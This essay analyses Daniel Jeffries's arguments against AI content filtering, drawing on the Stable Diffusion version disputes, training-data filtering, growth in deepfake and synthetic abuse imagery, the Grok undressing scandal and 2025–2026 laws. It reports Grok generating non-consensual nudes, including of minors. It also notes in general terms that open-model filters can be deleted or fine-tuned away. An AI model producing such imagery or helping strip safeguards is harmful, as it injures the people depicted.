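# Daniel Jeffries on content filtering, model censorship and AI ethics

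## Jeffries, Stability AI and the Stable Diffusion disputes of 2022

Daniel Jeffries is a technology writer and entrepreneur who criticises companies for locking up or filtering AI models that generate text, images or other media. He thinks such restrictions treat adults as if they cannot be trusted with a tool. He spent about a decade at the open-source software company Red Hat. His profile on the site of the machine-learning podcast TWIML AI, *Dan Jeffries*, also lists the data company Pachyderm and Kentauros AI, which he founded and runs. It lists him as Chief Intelligence Officer at Stability AI too, the company most associated with the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Freethink's *Daniel Jeffries*, he is also managing director of the AI Infrastructure Alliance and writes the newsletter Future History.

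In October 2022, while at Stability AI, Jeffries publicly defended the company's decision to hold back a model, and he wanted new policies on explicit material. His later work shows little sign of this position. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, he found it bizarre that anyone would attack open source at all.

### Where developers and governments can restrict a model

What Jeffries was defending depends on which restrictions still hold once a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are public. Anyone can download, run and modify a model with published weights, known as an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on a company's servers, and users reach it only through a service that can check inputs and outputs.

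Developers can intervene earliest in the training data. If they remove nude photographs before training, the model learns little about nudity. Brooks (2023), writing to US senators for Stability, recommended that developers assess datasets for safety, bias and suitability before training on them. Brooks also wrote that developers can correct a model's behaviour later by training a new model or by "fine-tuning" the existing one, which means training it a little further on additional data. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse, meaning to decline all or part of a user's request.

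A content filter, by contrast, is a separate program that runs alongside the model and blocks certain requests or outputs. Stability AI filters the text of prompts on its own hosted products and uses classifiers to look for NSFW ("not safe for work") images, meaning nude, sexual or otherwise explicit ones. Developers can also prohibit certain uses in a licence or keep the weights to themselves. Governments can pass laws that target either the person who misuses a model or the company that releases it.

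Publishing the weights defeats many of these controls. Anyone who runs the model at home can delete the filter from the code, and anyone with some skill can fine-tune refusals away. A company can't recall copies that thousands of people already have. The licence still binds them, but the licensor can't see what happens on a private computer. Data filtering lasts better because changing a setting can't restore what the model never learned, though a user can still teach it the missing material. Microsoft Azure's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* describes a fine-tuning method called DreamBooth that needs only five to ten pictures of a subject, which suggests how easy such teaching had become, including adding a real person's face. Criminal law is weakened least because it applies to people and doesn't require access to the model. A law aimed at the release, such as an export control, comes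 too late for copies already in circulation.

However, many people who use an open model never handle its weights. Stability AI (2023) explained to a House committee that developers adapt an open model and the public then uses it through a hosted application, where the operator can put filters back. Open weights therefore make restrictions far less effective against determined users than against casual ones.

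### Censorship, paternalism, harm and offence

People on all sides of the Stable Diffusion disputes used the word "censorship", often to mean different things. A state censors when it uses law, or the threat of law, to stop people from making, sharing or seeing material. Those people cannot simply go elsewhere, and they may face punishment. In a looser sense, a company censors when it declines to make or carry certain material. Its customers can switch to a competitor if one exists, and if the model's weights are open, they can also keep the older version, which the company cannot take back. Much of what happened in 2022 looks like an awkward case in between, where an official pressures a company and the company then restricts its product "voluntarily".

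Paternalism means restricting people's choices for their own good, without their consent. Whether a rule is paternalistic depends on the reason behind it. A company that blocks nude images because it thinks they are bad for the user is paternalistic. If it blocks the same images because some users will make fake nudes of their classmates, it is protecting other people, and a critic needs a different objection, perhaps that the rule blocks far too many innocent users.

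Harm also differs from offence. Harm sets back someone's interests or violates their rights, while offence shocks or disgusts without doing either. Non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a real person, including synthetic ones, made or shared without that person's consent) is a plain case of harm, while a gory fantasy painting is at most offensive. Developers have not always separated the two. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, which describes the model and its limits, lists as misuses both impersonating people without their consent and creating images that people would foreseeably find "disturbing, distressing, or offensive", a description that covers a fair amount of serious art. Stability had applied the same list to version 1.

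### From the August release to Eshoo's letter

Stability AI first gave Stable Diffusion to researchers, then released the code and weights to everyone on 22 August 2022. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted that the released model ran on most recent consumer hardware. The licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use and required anyone who passed the model on to include the same terms. The software package also included a safety classifier, switched on by default, that checked finished images. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* said the classifier was meant to remove outputs that "may not be desired by the model user" and that users could readily adjust it.

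A filter that spares users what they do not want to see, and that they can turn off, is hardly paternalistic, but it is also useless against a user who means to hurt someone. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker was not very accurate either. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) could not use it to measure inappropriate images because it flagged too many harmless ones.

A month later Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to the National Security Advisor and the director of the White House science office. In the letter, which Vote Smart reproduces in full, she called the release unsafe and asked them to use any powers they had, including export controls. She reported that users had posted generated photographs of violently beaten Asian women, and that threads on the message board 4chan contained pornography made with the model, some of it showing real people.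 She pointed out that anyone could bypass the filter by using the open-source code. She also quoted Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder and chief executive, who had told users to make NSFW or offensive things on their own graphics cards once the model was out.

Eshoo's point about real people is her strongest, because the victim is identifiable and the harm does not depend on anybody's taste. Her claim about sexual images of minors was an inference. She said that the open release made the extent of illegal use unknowable, and that such images were "plausible and probable". The fear was reasonable, but in September 2022 she could not document it. She also listed propaganda, violent imagery and pornography in general among the content that OpenAI's rival system DALL-E 2 blocked and Stable Diffusion did not. Much of that is lawful in the United States, and here her letter moves from harm to offence.

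Ryan Khurana, who worked for a generative AI company, argued in *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2022) that the First Amendment protects a great deal of repugnant speech, and that the law should punish people who use a general-purpose tool illegally instead of restricting the tool in advance. Jeffries soon made a similar case, using Photoshop and knives as comparisons. Khurana also correctly observed that Stability offered the public a restricted service alongside the unrestricted code, but this does not answer Eshoo, who was worried about the code.

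Eshoo wrote a second letter on 18 October, this time about biosecurity. According to DataGuidance, she again used Stable Diffusion as an example of a release without proper safeguards. She didn't announce the letter until 25 October, so it can't have shaped the public argument over version 1.5, which had started a few days earlier.

### Jeffries's October post and the fight over version 1.5

Users had been expecting version 1.5 for weeks, but Stability did not release it. In October, Jeffries explained why in a post on Future History. He argued that regulators, members of the public and people in the machine-learning community had raised reasonable concerns about what users might do with Stable Diffusion. If the company ignored them, he said, open-source AI might not survive, because governments could make it impossible for anyone to release a powerful model. Stability would therefore move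 more slowly and work out policies on explicit material and on releases.

This is a defence of restriction from a man now known for attacking it. The two positions can be reconciled, because Jeffries argued that some self-restraint now will keep open models legal later, and a person can believe that while also thinking that adults can handle explicit images and that the regulators are prudish. Still, he accepted that a developer bears some responsibility at the moment of release, and he treated outside objections to the model as reasonable. Both concessions are hard to square with a simple "blame the user" view. His reasoning also has the uncomfortable consequence that any official who threatens loudly enough gets a say in what a model may draw. He was writing as an officer of the company, too, so it is hard to judge how much of the post was personal conviction.

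In the same month Runway, a startup whose researcher Patrick Esser had helped to create Stable Diffusion, released version 1.5 itself. The edit history of Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022) on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, dates the release to about 20 October. Stability asked Hugging Face to take the model down. Hugging Face staff member julien-c announced the request in *Legal issue(s)*, writing that Stability had described the model as a leak of its intellectual property and that Hugging Face was flagging the page while it waited for a formal legal claim.

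Runway's chief executive replied in the same thread that there had been no breach. He wrote that Esser and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich had developed the model under a licence that allowed redistribution, and he thanked Stability for donating the computing power to retrain it. Stability's lawyers soon withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the report.

Stability AI seems to have had a weak claim to ownership of Stable Diffusion. Its own *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* had said in the summer that Esser and Rombach led the work. Björn Ommer, the professor in charge of the research, later told Forbes that Stability had not even known about the model when his group created it, as PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) reported. Mostaque answered that the company had always called itself a collaborator. In a later submission, Stability stated without complaint that Runway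 had released version 1.5, and said that it alone had developed the series from version 2.0 onward.

Users in the thread took the dispute to be about nudity, though formally it was not, and several thanked Runway for publishing a model they believed Stability had wanted to censor. It isn't certain whether Jeffries's post came before or after Runway's release. Commenters began sharing an explanatory article, quite possibly his, only after the model was out, and one concluded from it that Eshoo was to blame for everything.

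Some of the comments in julien-c's thread were abusive, but a few made serious arguments. One user argued that restricting later versions would stop few abusers, because version 1.4 was already out and people had quickly learned to disable its filter. The restrictions would also keep artists from generating nudes and lead everyone else to stay on the old model, so this user preferred detecting and prosecuting illegal uses. Another wanted the model to be capable of everything, with an output filter that each user or web service could keep or remove, and predicted that filtering the training data would damage other abilities as well. A third argued that nobody teaches an artist to draw clothed people while hiding what a body looks like.

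Some users in the thread defended Stability. One warned that Runway might have destroyed open-source AI by provoking Congress, which is close to Jeffries's own argument. When somebody protested that nobody censors Photoshop, the same user pointed out that Photoshop refuses to edit images of banknotes. The thread shows only the views of keen early users who went looking for the new model on the day it appeared, so it isn't evidence of what the wider public thought of the filter.

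### Version 2.0 and the filtered training data

In November, Stability released version 2.0 after removing NSFW images from the training data, as the users in that thread had feared. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quoted Mostaque's explanation on Discord: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model."

The reasoning behind this is sound as far as it goes. An image model can combine things that appear only separately in its training data. If the data includes children and naked adults, someone can ask for a picture that combines the two, even if the data contains no such picture. A hosted service can try to block that request. An open model has no operator to screen requests, so the developer has to remove one of the two from the training data, and nudity is the more practical choice because a general-purpose image model would be expected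 to depict children.

Critics called this censorship anyway. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community project devoted to NSFW images, objected that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw. The project planned to raise money for models without restrictions. Mostaque replied that none of the critics had explained why anyone should publish a model that could draw both children and explicit scenes, and that they were free to fine-tune the explicit material back in.

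His first answer is hard to rebut, and it also answers the charge of paternalism, because Mostaque wanted to protect children, not the model's adult users. The second answer weakens the first. If adults can restore the missing material with modest effort, so can an abuser, and the combination Mostaque feared becomes possible again. The filter still had some value, because the base model could not produce that combination at the start and an abuser needed some skill and intent to change that, but this falls well short of prevention.

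Users also confused several changes in version 2.0. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, noted that it made images of celebrities harder to produce and no longer imitated named artists such as Greg Rutkowski. Many users took this for more censorship. Mostaque attributed it to a new text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers the image model can use. The new encoder had not learned many of the artists and celebrities that OpenAI's earlier one had. *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, published by The Algorithmic Bridge, reported that many users found version 2.0 a step back, so they were reacting to more than the nudity filter.

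The filter did do damage of its own, as the model cards show. Stability trained on a subset of LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned images. A classifier gave each image a "punsafe" score from 0 to 1, which can be read as the estimated probability that the image is explicit. For version 2.0, Stability used a cut-off of 0.1, which the card calls conservative, and removed every image that scored above it, including those rated 85 percent likely to be harmless.

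In a hypothetical set of a million images, 30,000 are explicit. Of these, 99 percent score above 0.1 and 80 percent score above 0.98. Of the harmless images, 10 percent score above 0.1 and 0.2 percent score above 0.98.

| Cut-off | Explicit images removed | Explicit images left in | Harmless images removed | Harmless share of all removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29,700 | 300 | 97,000 | 77% |
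| 0.98 | 24,000 | 6,000 | 1,940 | 7% |

With the strict cut-off, about three in four discarded images are harmless, even though the classifier correctly classifies nine in ten harmless images, because harmless images are far more common than explicit ones. The loose cut-off keeps nearly all of the harmless images but lets through twenty times as much explicit material. No setting avoids both errors unless the classifier improves.

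A classifier that looks for naked bodies makes its mistakes on pictures with bodies in them, so it removes far more harmless portraits and pictures of swimmers than pictures of kitchens. Stability AI acknowledged the problem within weeks in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). Version 2.0 had become better at architecture and landscapes, but the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". As a result, users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, which supported the concern about anatomy that a user had raised in October.

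For version 2.1 Stability moved the cut-off to 0.98. The company said that the new setting still stripped out adult content while it produced fewer false positives. Both can be true, but a cut-off of 0.98 keeps every explicit image about which the classifier is merely fairly sure, and Stability had justified the removal of such images on grounds of child safety only weeks earlier. The company did not retrain from scratch. According to Hugging Face's *coreml-stable-diffusion-2-1-base*, a copy of the card for Apple's software, the smaller version 2.1 model is the 2.0 model plus 220,000 further training steps with the looser filter. The 2.0 model had already had 1.4 million steps with the strict one, so only about one step in seven used the wider data. (The general description of the training data in Microsoft Azure's copy of the 2.1 card still gives 0.1, and anyone who stops reading there will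 get the wrong figure.)

When Stable Diffusion 3 came out in 2024 and rendered human anatomy poorly, some users blamed the removal of adult content from its training data, as users had with version 2, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3’s Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*. By then Jeffries had left Stability and was attacking filtered models himself.

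## Late 2022: his case for blaming the user, not the tool

In his October post, Jeffries had accepted that a developer bears some responsibility at release. Within weeks he was arguing that people had begun to hold AI companies responsible for far too much. In *AI*, a podcast episode made for the motion-design school School of Motion, the host, Korenman, asked him what companies like Stability were doing to prevent the worst uses of image generators. The episode page gives no recording date, but Jeffries mentions that *The Crown* has "just dropped", which points to November 2022. The transcript is machine-generated and conveys his meaning more reliably than his exact words.

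### The argument step by step

Jeffries starts from the idea that every technology lies on a range from mostly good uses to mostly bad ones. A lamp is near the good end, although someone could hit you with it. A gun is nearer the bad end, although its owner can hunt with it or protect a family. He puts AI in the middle, but he expects its benefits to be much larger than its harm because he believes the vast majority of people are good and will use it well.

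Jeffries says that if somebody does something wrong or illegal with a model, that person should take the blame. He finds it strange and worrying that people expect AI companies to prevent every possible misuse, because they don't expect this of other companies. Nobody, he says, told Adobe's executives to withdraw Photoshop until they could guarantee that people would never again use it to put a celebrity's head on another body. Banks issue credit cards without first working out every way a customer might commit fraud, and manufacturers sell kitchen knives that can stab. He applies this reasoning even to a drug-discovery model that could also propose poisons, because a rogue chemist could always have made poison.

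He is right that nobody can guarantee a harmless tool, but his own examples suggest that makers still have some duty to limit harm, even if the user is entirely to blame for misuse. Banks don't guarantee that fraud won't happen, but they watch card payments for signs of it and often refund the victims. Photoshop refuses to edit banknotes, as a user in the Hugging Face thread had pointed out.

Jeffries also proposed a "green team", and said Stability was setting one up. Companies already use red teams, which look for harmful uses of a product before its release. A green team would instead count the benefits people lose if the company withholds the model. He had in mind synthetic scans for cancer research and humbler uses such as previewing wallpaper in a room.

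A green team is a sensible correction, since a red team alone supplies only reasons for delay. But as Jeffries says elsewhere in the interview, no team can think of everything people will do with an open model, so a green team would miss many benefits, just as a red team misses many harms. It also has to count only the benefits that the restriction under discussion would prevent. Withholding an entire model might deprive researchers of synthetic scans, but a filter on nude images would block very few of them. The person who previews wallpaper is usually not the person whose face ends up in someone else's pornography, so a large total of benefits doesn't compensate the victim.

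### The restrictions and remedies he accepts

Jeffries would heavily regulate or ban AI designed to kill, though he suspects that an arms race may defeat any ban. When Korenman brought up nuclear weapons, Jeffries called the comparison with AI in general absurd, because a nuclear weapon exists to destroy things and most AI does not. He also condemns totalitarian states that use AI to extend surveillance, and thinks people should protest against such systems and keep them out of their own societies. He rejects copyright in an artistic style, but he is more accommodating about training data than many of his allies and would let artists opt out.

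He prefers technical remedies for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. He said Stability was starting a community contest, worth about $200,000, to build deepfake detectors that the company would release as open source. He expected detection to develop as spam filtering had. Early filters used hand-written rules and caught perhaps 60 or 70 percent of junk mail. Statistical filters did better, spammers found ways around them, the filters improved again, and most people now see very little spam. He also mentioned hidden watermarks in generated images and cryptographic methods that would authenticate a photograph as it leaves the camera.

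These remedies suit Korenman's example, a fake video of a president that might start a war, because the damage depends on people believing the video. They do much less for a woman in a fake nude, which humiliates her even if her classmates or colleagues know it is fake. The comparison with spam also fails here, because people who trade fake nudes, unlike people who receive spam, want to see the material.

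His seatbelt example is harder to fit with the rest. Jeffries recalls that people once argued fiercely over whether the state could force them to wear seatbelts, and that hardly anyone thinks about it now. He offers this as evidence that societies settle on reasonable rules for new technology after some dispute. But a seatbelt law is close to a textbook case of paternalism, since it mainly protects the person who would rather not wear one. Governments also made carmakers fit the belts. The example therefore supports rules that protect adults from themselves and duties on the manufacturer, both of which he is usually thought to oppose.

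### A line between harm and offence

Jeffries doesn't define harm or offence in the interview, so readers can only infer the distinction from his examples. He condemns fraud, stabbing, poisoning, killing machines and mass surveillance, which all injure people or violate their rights. Nothing he condemns is merely shocking. His examples suggest he thinks society should punish uses that injure someone, leave merely offensive ones alone, and restrict a tool itself only when its purpose is to injure.

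A lawful nude of an invented adult, or of a model who agreed to it, is the easy case, because it has no victim.

By this reasoning, a racist caricature should also be allowed, even though it is offensive, often deeply so. A user who sends one to a Black colleague every morning is harassing a particular person and is to blame for it. A company may still decline to draw such pictures on its own service, but it would need a reason other than harm.

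A fake nude of a real person is harmful, and whoever makes it has wronged that person. A general image model passes the purpose test because nearly all of its uses are innocent, but a "nudify" or "undressing" app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, fails it. Jeffries never says so, but his reasons for banning killing machines seem to justify banning these apps.

Synthetic child abuse imagery is the hardest case for the reconstruction. A picture showing a real child's face has a victim, but if the child is wholly invented, there is no identifiable victim, and a narrow reading would call the image merely offensive. Hardly anyone would accept that, and there is no reason to think Jeffries would. The obvious fix is to count indirect harm. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an article by AI safety specialists, explains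 that realistic synthetic images add to the millions of files that hotlines already receive and make it harder to find children in danger.

However, once indirect harm counts, someone can argue that racist caricatures also cause it, by making violence against a group seem more acceptable. Where to draw the line then depends on how direct and well documented each harm is. The evidence is much more concrete for child abuse imagery.

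### Abuse material in the training data

In December 2023, about a year after the interview, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of LAION-5B, the image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. According to Cybernetic Forests' *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI*, the study's main finding was that more than 1,000 links in the collection led to verified child sexual abuse material.

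Nobody could check billions of links by hand, so Thiel used the collection's "punsafe" scores to pick out the entries most likely to be explicit. He then ran these through PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. He also searched for pictures that resembled the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results. This method mostly finds images the authorities have already catalogued, or ones much like them, and only where the link still works, so the true number was probably higher.

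A thousand links is a tiny share of billions, and the study doesn't establish that these images taught the model to produce abuse material. As Mostaque had said, a model can combine the concepts of children and nudity without them. But the finding weakens the Photoshop comparison. Adobe didn't build Photoshop from photographs of crimes. Stable Diffusion's users didn't put those images in its training data, and only the people who assembled the data or trained on it could have removed them.

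Stability told IEEE Spectrum that it had filtered the data for models after version 1.5, and the filter for version 2.0 would probably have removed most such images. In July 2024, after Jeffries had left, Stability joined the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material online. IWF (2024) said the company would get access to the charity's list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Such a list can help a developer clean a dataset, but it can't be used to match images a model has newly generated.

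Version 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face that summer, after more than six million downloads in a single month. It remained available on Civitai, another model-sharing site, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

### The growth of image abuse

IWF analysts identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to the charity's newest figures in Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Girls appeared in 98 percent of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. The IWF also counted 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, many of the latter showing real, recognisable children (*AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*, 2026). According to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), 2,230 of the 2025 videos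 fell into the most extreme category in UK law.

The headline rise of 40 percent should be read with care. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) counted 8,029 images and videos in 2025, up 14 percent. That implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them still images, so the number of stills seems to have dropped in 2025 before rising again. Even so, 6,310 in six months is well above the 2024 rate. The totals also depend on how hard the analysts look, and they exclude material nobody has found.

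Children's own reports are less sensitive to this problem. In the first half of 2026, a British removal service received 420 reports from children who believed someone had faked sexual images of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* adds that some of the fakes may not have involved AI. ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* states that 268 of the reports staff had acted on by the end of June involved confirmed abuse material.

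Adults face the same kind of abuse on a larger scale. In late 2023 the analytics firm Graphika found dozens of undressing services, many built on open-source image generators. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that by October 2026 the ten most popular sites were drawing more than 38 million visits a month. Not every visit creates a victim, but these sites have few innocent uses.

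The best-known case involved Grok, the general chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok would undress people in ordinary photographs. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among those affected. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 for the child abuse images alone, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. She also cites internal documents that suggest Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users.

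X responded much as Jeffries might have in 2022. When the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January, the company pointed to a statement that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. But Jeffries was defending an open model, whereas xAI ran Grok on its own service, received every request and produced every picture. Because xAI did more than supply a tool, it could hardly blame the user.

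xAI promised to improve, but in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that still found explicit material on the platform. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, describes the case as a test of whether an AI company is liable for what its model produces.

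### Cheap tools and late punishment

Jeffries may well be right that most people are good, but the number of victims also depends on how easy it is to make the images. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 million people use image software and 99.9 percent of them would never make a fake nude of anybody. That leaves 10,000 who would. If the job takes hours in Photoshop, perhaps 2 percent of the 10,000 have the skill and patience, and each of them targets two people a year, which makes 400 victims. If an app does the job in seconds, all 10,000 can do it without any change in their character, and each might target ten people a year, which makes 100,000 victims, or 250 times as many.

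Jeffries concedes in the interview that AI might make such fakes easier to produce, but he treats this as minor because Photoshop could already do it. In the example, that greater ease accounts for the whole difference. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that AI coding tools also help people without technical knowledge build and maintain abusive websites.

Punishment also comes too late for many victims, if it comes at all. Even if the police in the invented example convicted one offender in 20, which would be remarkable, 95,000 victims would never see anybody punished, and the other 5,000 would see it only after the pictures had spread.

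Jeffries's side can reply that a general filter also blocks people who have done nothing wrong. If 5 percent of the same 10 million users make lawful nudes, such as life drawings or medical illustrations, a ban on nudity stops 500,000 people to hinder 10,000 abusers. Losing a drawing tool is a much smaller harm than appearing in fake pornography, so these numbers can't settle the matter, but they are a good reason to prefer a narrower rule where one would work.

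### Laws against abusers, hosts and toolmakers

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 fits Jeffries's principle fairly closely. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and does not require image models to filter anything. Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), a notice from the US Federal Trade Commission, explains that platforms must also remove such images, and copies of them, within 48 hours of a request. In May 2026 the commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America.

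At least one serious abuser has gone to prison. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years. His crimes also involved real explicit images and threats of violence against numerous victims, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for a single fake. In June 2026, the Justice Department also seized websites that carried fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). Neither action requires the maker of an undressing tool to stop selling it.

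Britain and the European Union have gone further. British law forbids people to adapt or distribute models for making child abuse imagery, and building one can bring up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). This law restricts the tool, but the restriction depends on the tool's purpose, as does Jeffries's treatment of killing machines. Ofcom (2026) also warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate-image abuse.

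The EU ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Faisal (2026) explains in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* that it covers child abuse material and realistic intimate images of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. From the same date, providers whose generators were already on the market by August also had to mark their output in machine-readable form, which made one of Jeffries's voluntary remedies a legal duty. Kitson (2026) adds in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against such images.

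A rule can therefore be narrow and still bind the toolmaker. The EU ban depends on consent, so it doesn't cover nudes of invented people. A hosted service can comply by refusing to undress people in uploaded photographs, which restricts little lawful art. Compliance is harder for the developer of an open model, because the most durable control is filtering the training data, and that removes lawful nudes too. The argument against general filters is therefore much stronger for open models than for Grok.

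Neither approach works unless someone enforces it. On the day the EU ban began, nine of the ten largest undressing sites were still online, and the only one that seemed to have gone was under Estonian law. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the EU already had rules that required X to assess and reduce such risks, and Vergnolle asks whether it needed a new ban or should have enforced the existing rules. Almost a year after the Grok images spread, the EU had still not reached a decision in its investigation of X.

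## 2023 and 2024: from image filters to a "filtered web"

Jeffries defended an image generator in 2022, but by the autumn of 2023 he was defending open AI in general. His concerns had also spread from images to what chatbots would let people read and write. He set out this position in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, which had appeared by 31 October 2023, when Malcolm (2023), a sympathetic reader, replied to it on the nettime mailing list.

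### The charge of paternalism

Jeffries writes that if the opponents of open-source AI win, nobody will be able to download a powerful model, and everyone will have to use hosted ones that companies have "safely castrated". He fears that a "filtered web" will replace the open web, where anyone can publish without an intermediary. In the filtered web, large models would repeat official talking points and keep people from "misinformation", which he thinks always means whatever the powerful dislike. He sees contempt for the public behind all this. Mimicking his opponents, he writes, "You see, you're too stupid to be trusted with powerful models," and adds that you might hurt yourself or others.

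The words "or others" weaken the charge, because a rule that protects other people isn't paternalistic. Jeffries also doesn't name any opponent who has called the public stupid.

"Always" is also too strong, because someone who tells voters that the polls open on Wednesday, when they close on Tuesday, is spreading misinformation no matter who is in power. lynx (2023), a much less friendly reader on nettime, objected that scientific consensus still exists and that people can usually tell facts from falsehoods. Jeffries's argument is stronger where experts disagree or the evidence is still coming in. In those cases, a company that filters misinformation has to take a side or avoid the subject, and its mistakes reach everybody who uses the model.

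### Failed institutions, secrecy and risk

Jeffries supports the charge by arguing that an organisation that deserves trust today may not deserve it tomorrow, because its people quit, retire and get fired. He imagines an environmental agency that later fills with staff who don't care about the environment. His real-world example is Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, which leaked personal data on about half the country and still handles that data.

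This is a good reason to worry about hosted chatbots. A company or its new owner can change the rules overnight, and users can't keep the old version as they could with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The Equifax case supports his argument less well, because the harm came from the release of data that should have stayed private. It suggests that companies will sometimes fail to keep model weights secret, but keeping them secret for two years would still give other people that time to prepare.

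He also calls the corporate firewall "security through obscurity" and points out that the best encryption algorithms are public, so that mathematicians everywhere can look for flaws. Cryptographers still keep the key secret, though, while a developer who publishes a model's weights keeps nothing back. Openness helps researchers find flaws in a model, as Jeffries says. But open-source software also gets safer because users install the fixes, and someone who downloads a model to abuse it has no reason to install them.

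His last argument is that everything worth having involves risk. By his figure, Americans have a 1 in 93 chance of dying in a car accident, and they still drive. People also fall in love, and they start companies that will probably fail. Free societies, he writes, let people "take on risk for themselves". The phrase fits love and start-ups, but driving also endangers pedestrians, which is one reason for driving tests and speed limits. A woman whose colleague makes a fake nude of her did not choose to take that risk. lynx answered this part of the essay by pointing to industrialisation, saying that some people were already worried about carbon dioxide in the 1910s, but policymakers took little notice and the result now threatens everyone.

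### Can anyone foresee misuse?

Jeffries writes that a million of the most creative hackers in one room still couldn't list all the ways people will abuse a system, and that the problems experts imagine are usually not the ones that occur. His evidence is OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, the language model it offered to developers from 2020. OpenAI had feared political disinformation but mostly got advertising spam.

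*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), the Fortune article Jeffries cites, reports this and attributes it to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Jeffries gets the passage about spam right, but he presents Kahn's paraphrase, that shipping products is the only way to discover misuse, as Murati's own words. That is a small slip. His claim that OpenAI's work on disinformation "proved a waste of time" is a bigger problem because the article doesn't support it.

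OpenAI had given a fuller account a year earlier in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation, including promotions for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It hadn't anticipated some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be. It had also limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because earlier propagandists wrote long articles, but a pilot study found that such limits barely affected violations, and the company came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger. This example supports Jeffries's case because OpenAI had anticipated the threat but misjudged the form it would take.

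The GPT-3 example supports releasing models early, as Jeffries wants, but it is a poor argument for releasing them openly, because OpenAI hosted the model itself. The company began with a small private group, reviewed what customers wanted to build and limited how much they could generate. The shortage of disinformation may partly reflect those controls. OpenAI also learned about the spam because it could monitor its own service. If it had published the weights, the spammers would have run the model on their own computers and the company would have learned far less.

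The original fear also had some basis. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, found that GPT-3 could write posts in the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory and, with a person helping to write the prompts, divisive messages aimed at particular groups. OpenAI hadn't dropped the subject either. After ChatGPT's launch, it published a paper on propaganda risks with several partners, The Decoder reported.

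Influence operations did turn up. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Finds More Chinese Groups Using ChatGPT for Malicious Purposes* (2025) describes accounts that OpenAI banned after they generated social media posts on political topics relevant to China. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), lists covert influence operations with scams and cyberattacks among the abuses the company tries to prevent. lynx had predicted roughly this in November 2023, theorizing that spammers adopt a new medium first and political manipulators come later. The bans don't show whether the posts persuaded anyone, and experts still disagree about how seriously to take the threat. When OpenAI downgraded persuasion as a risk in April 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the change a mistake, and an unnamed safety researcher who thought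 the terms of service could deal with such misuse.

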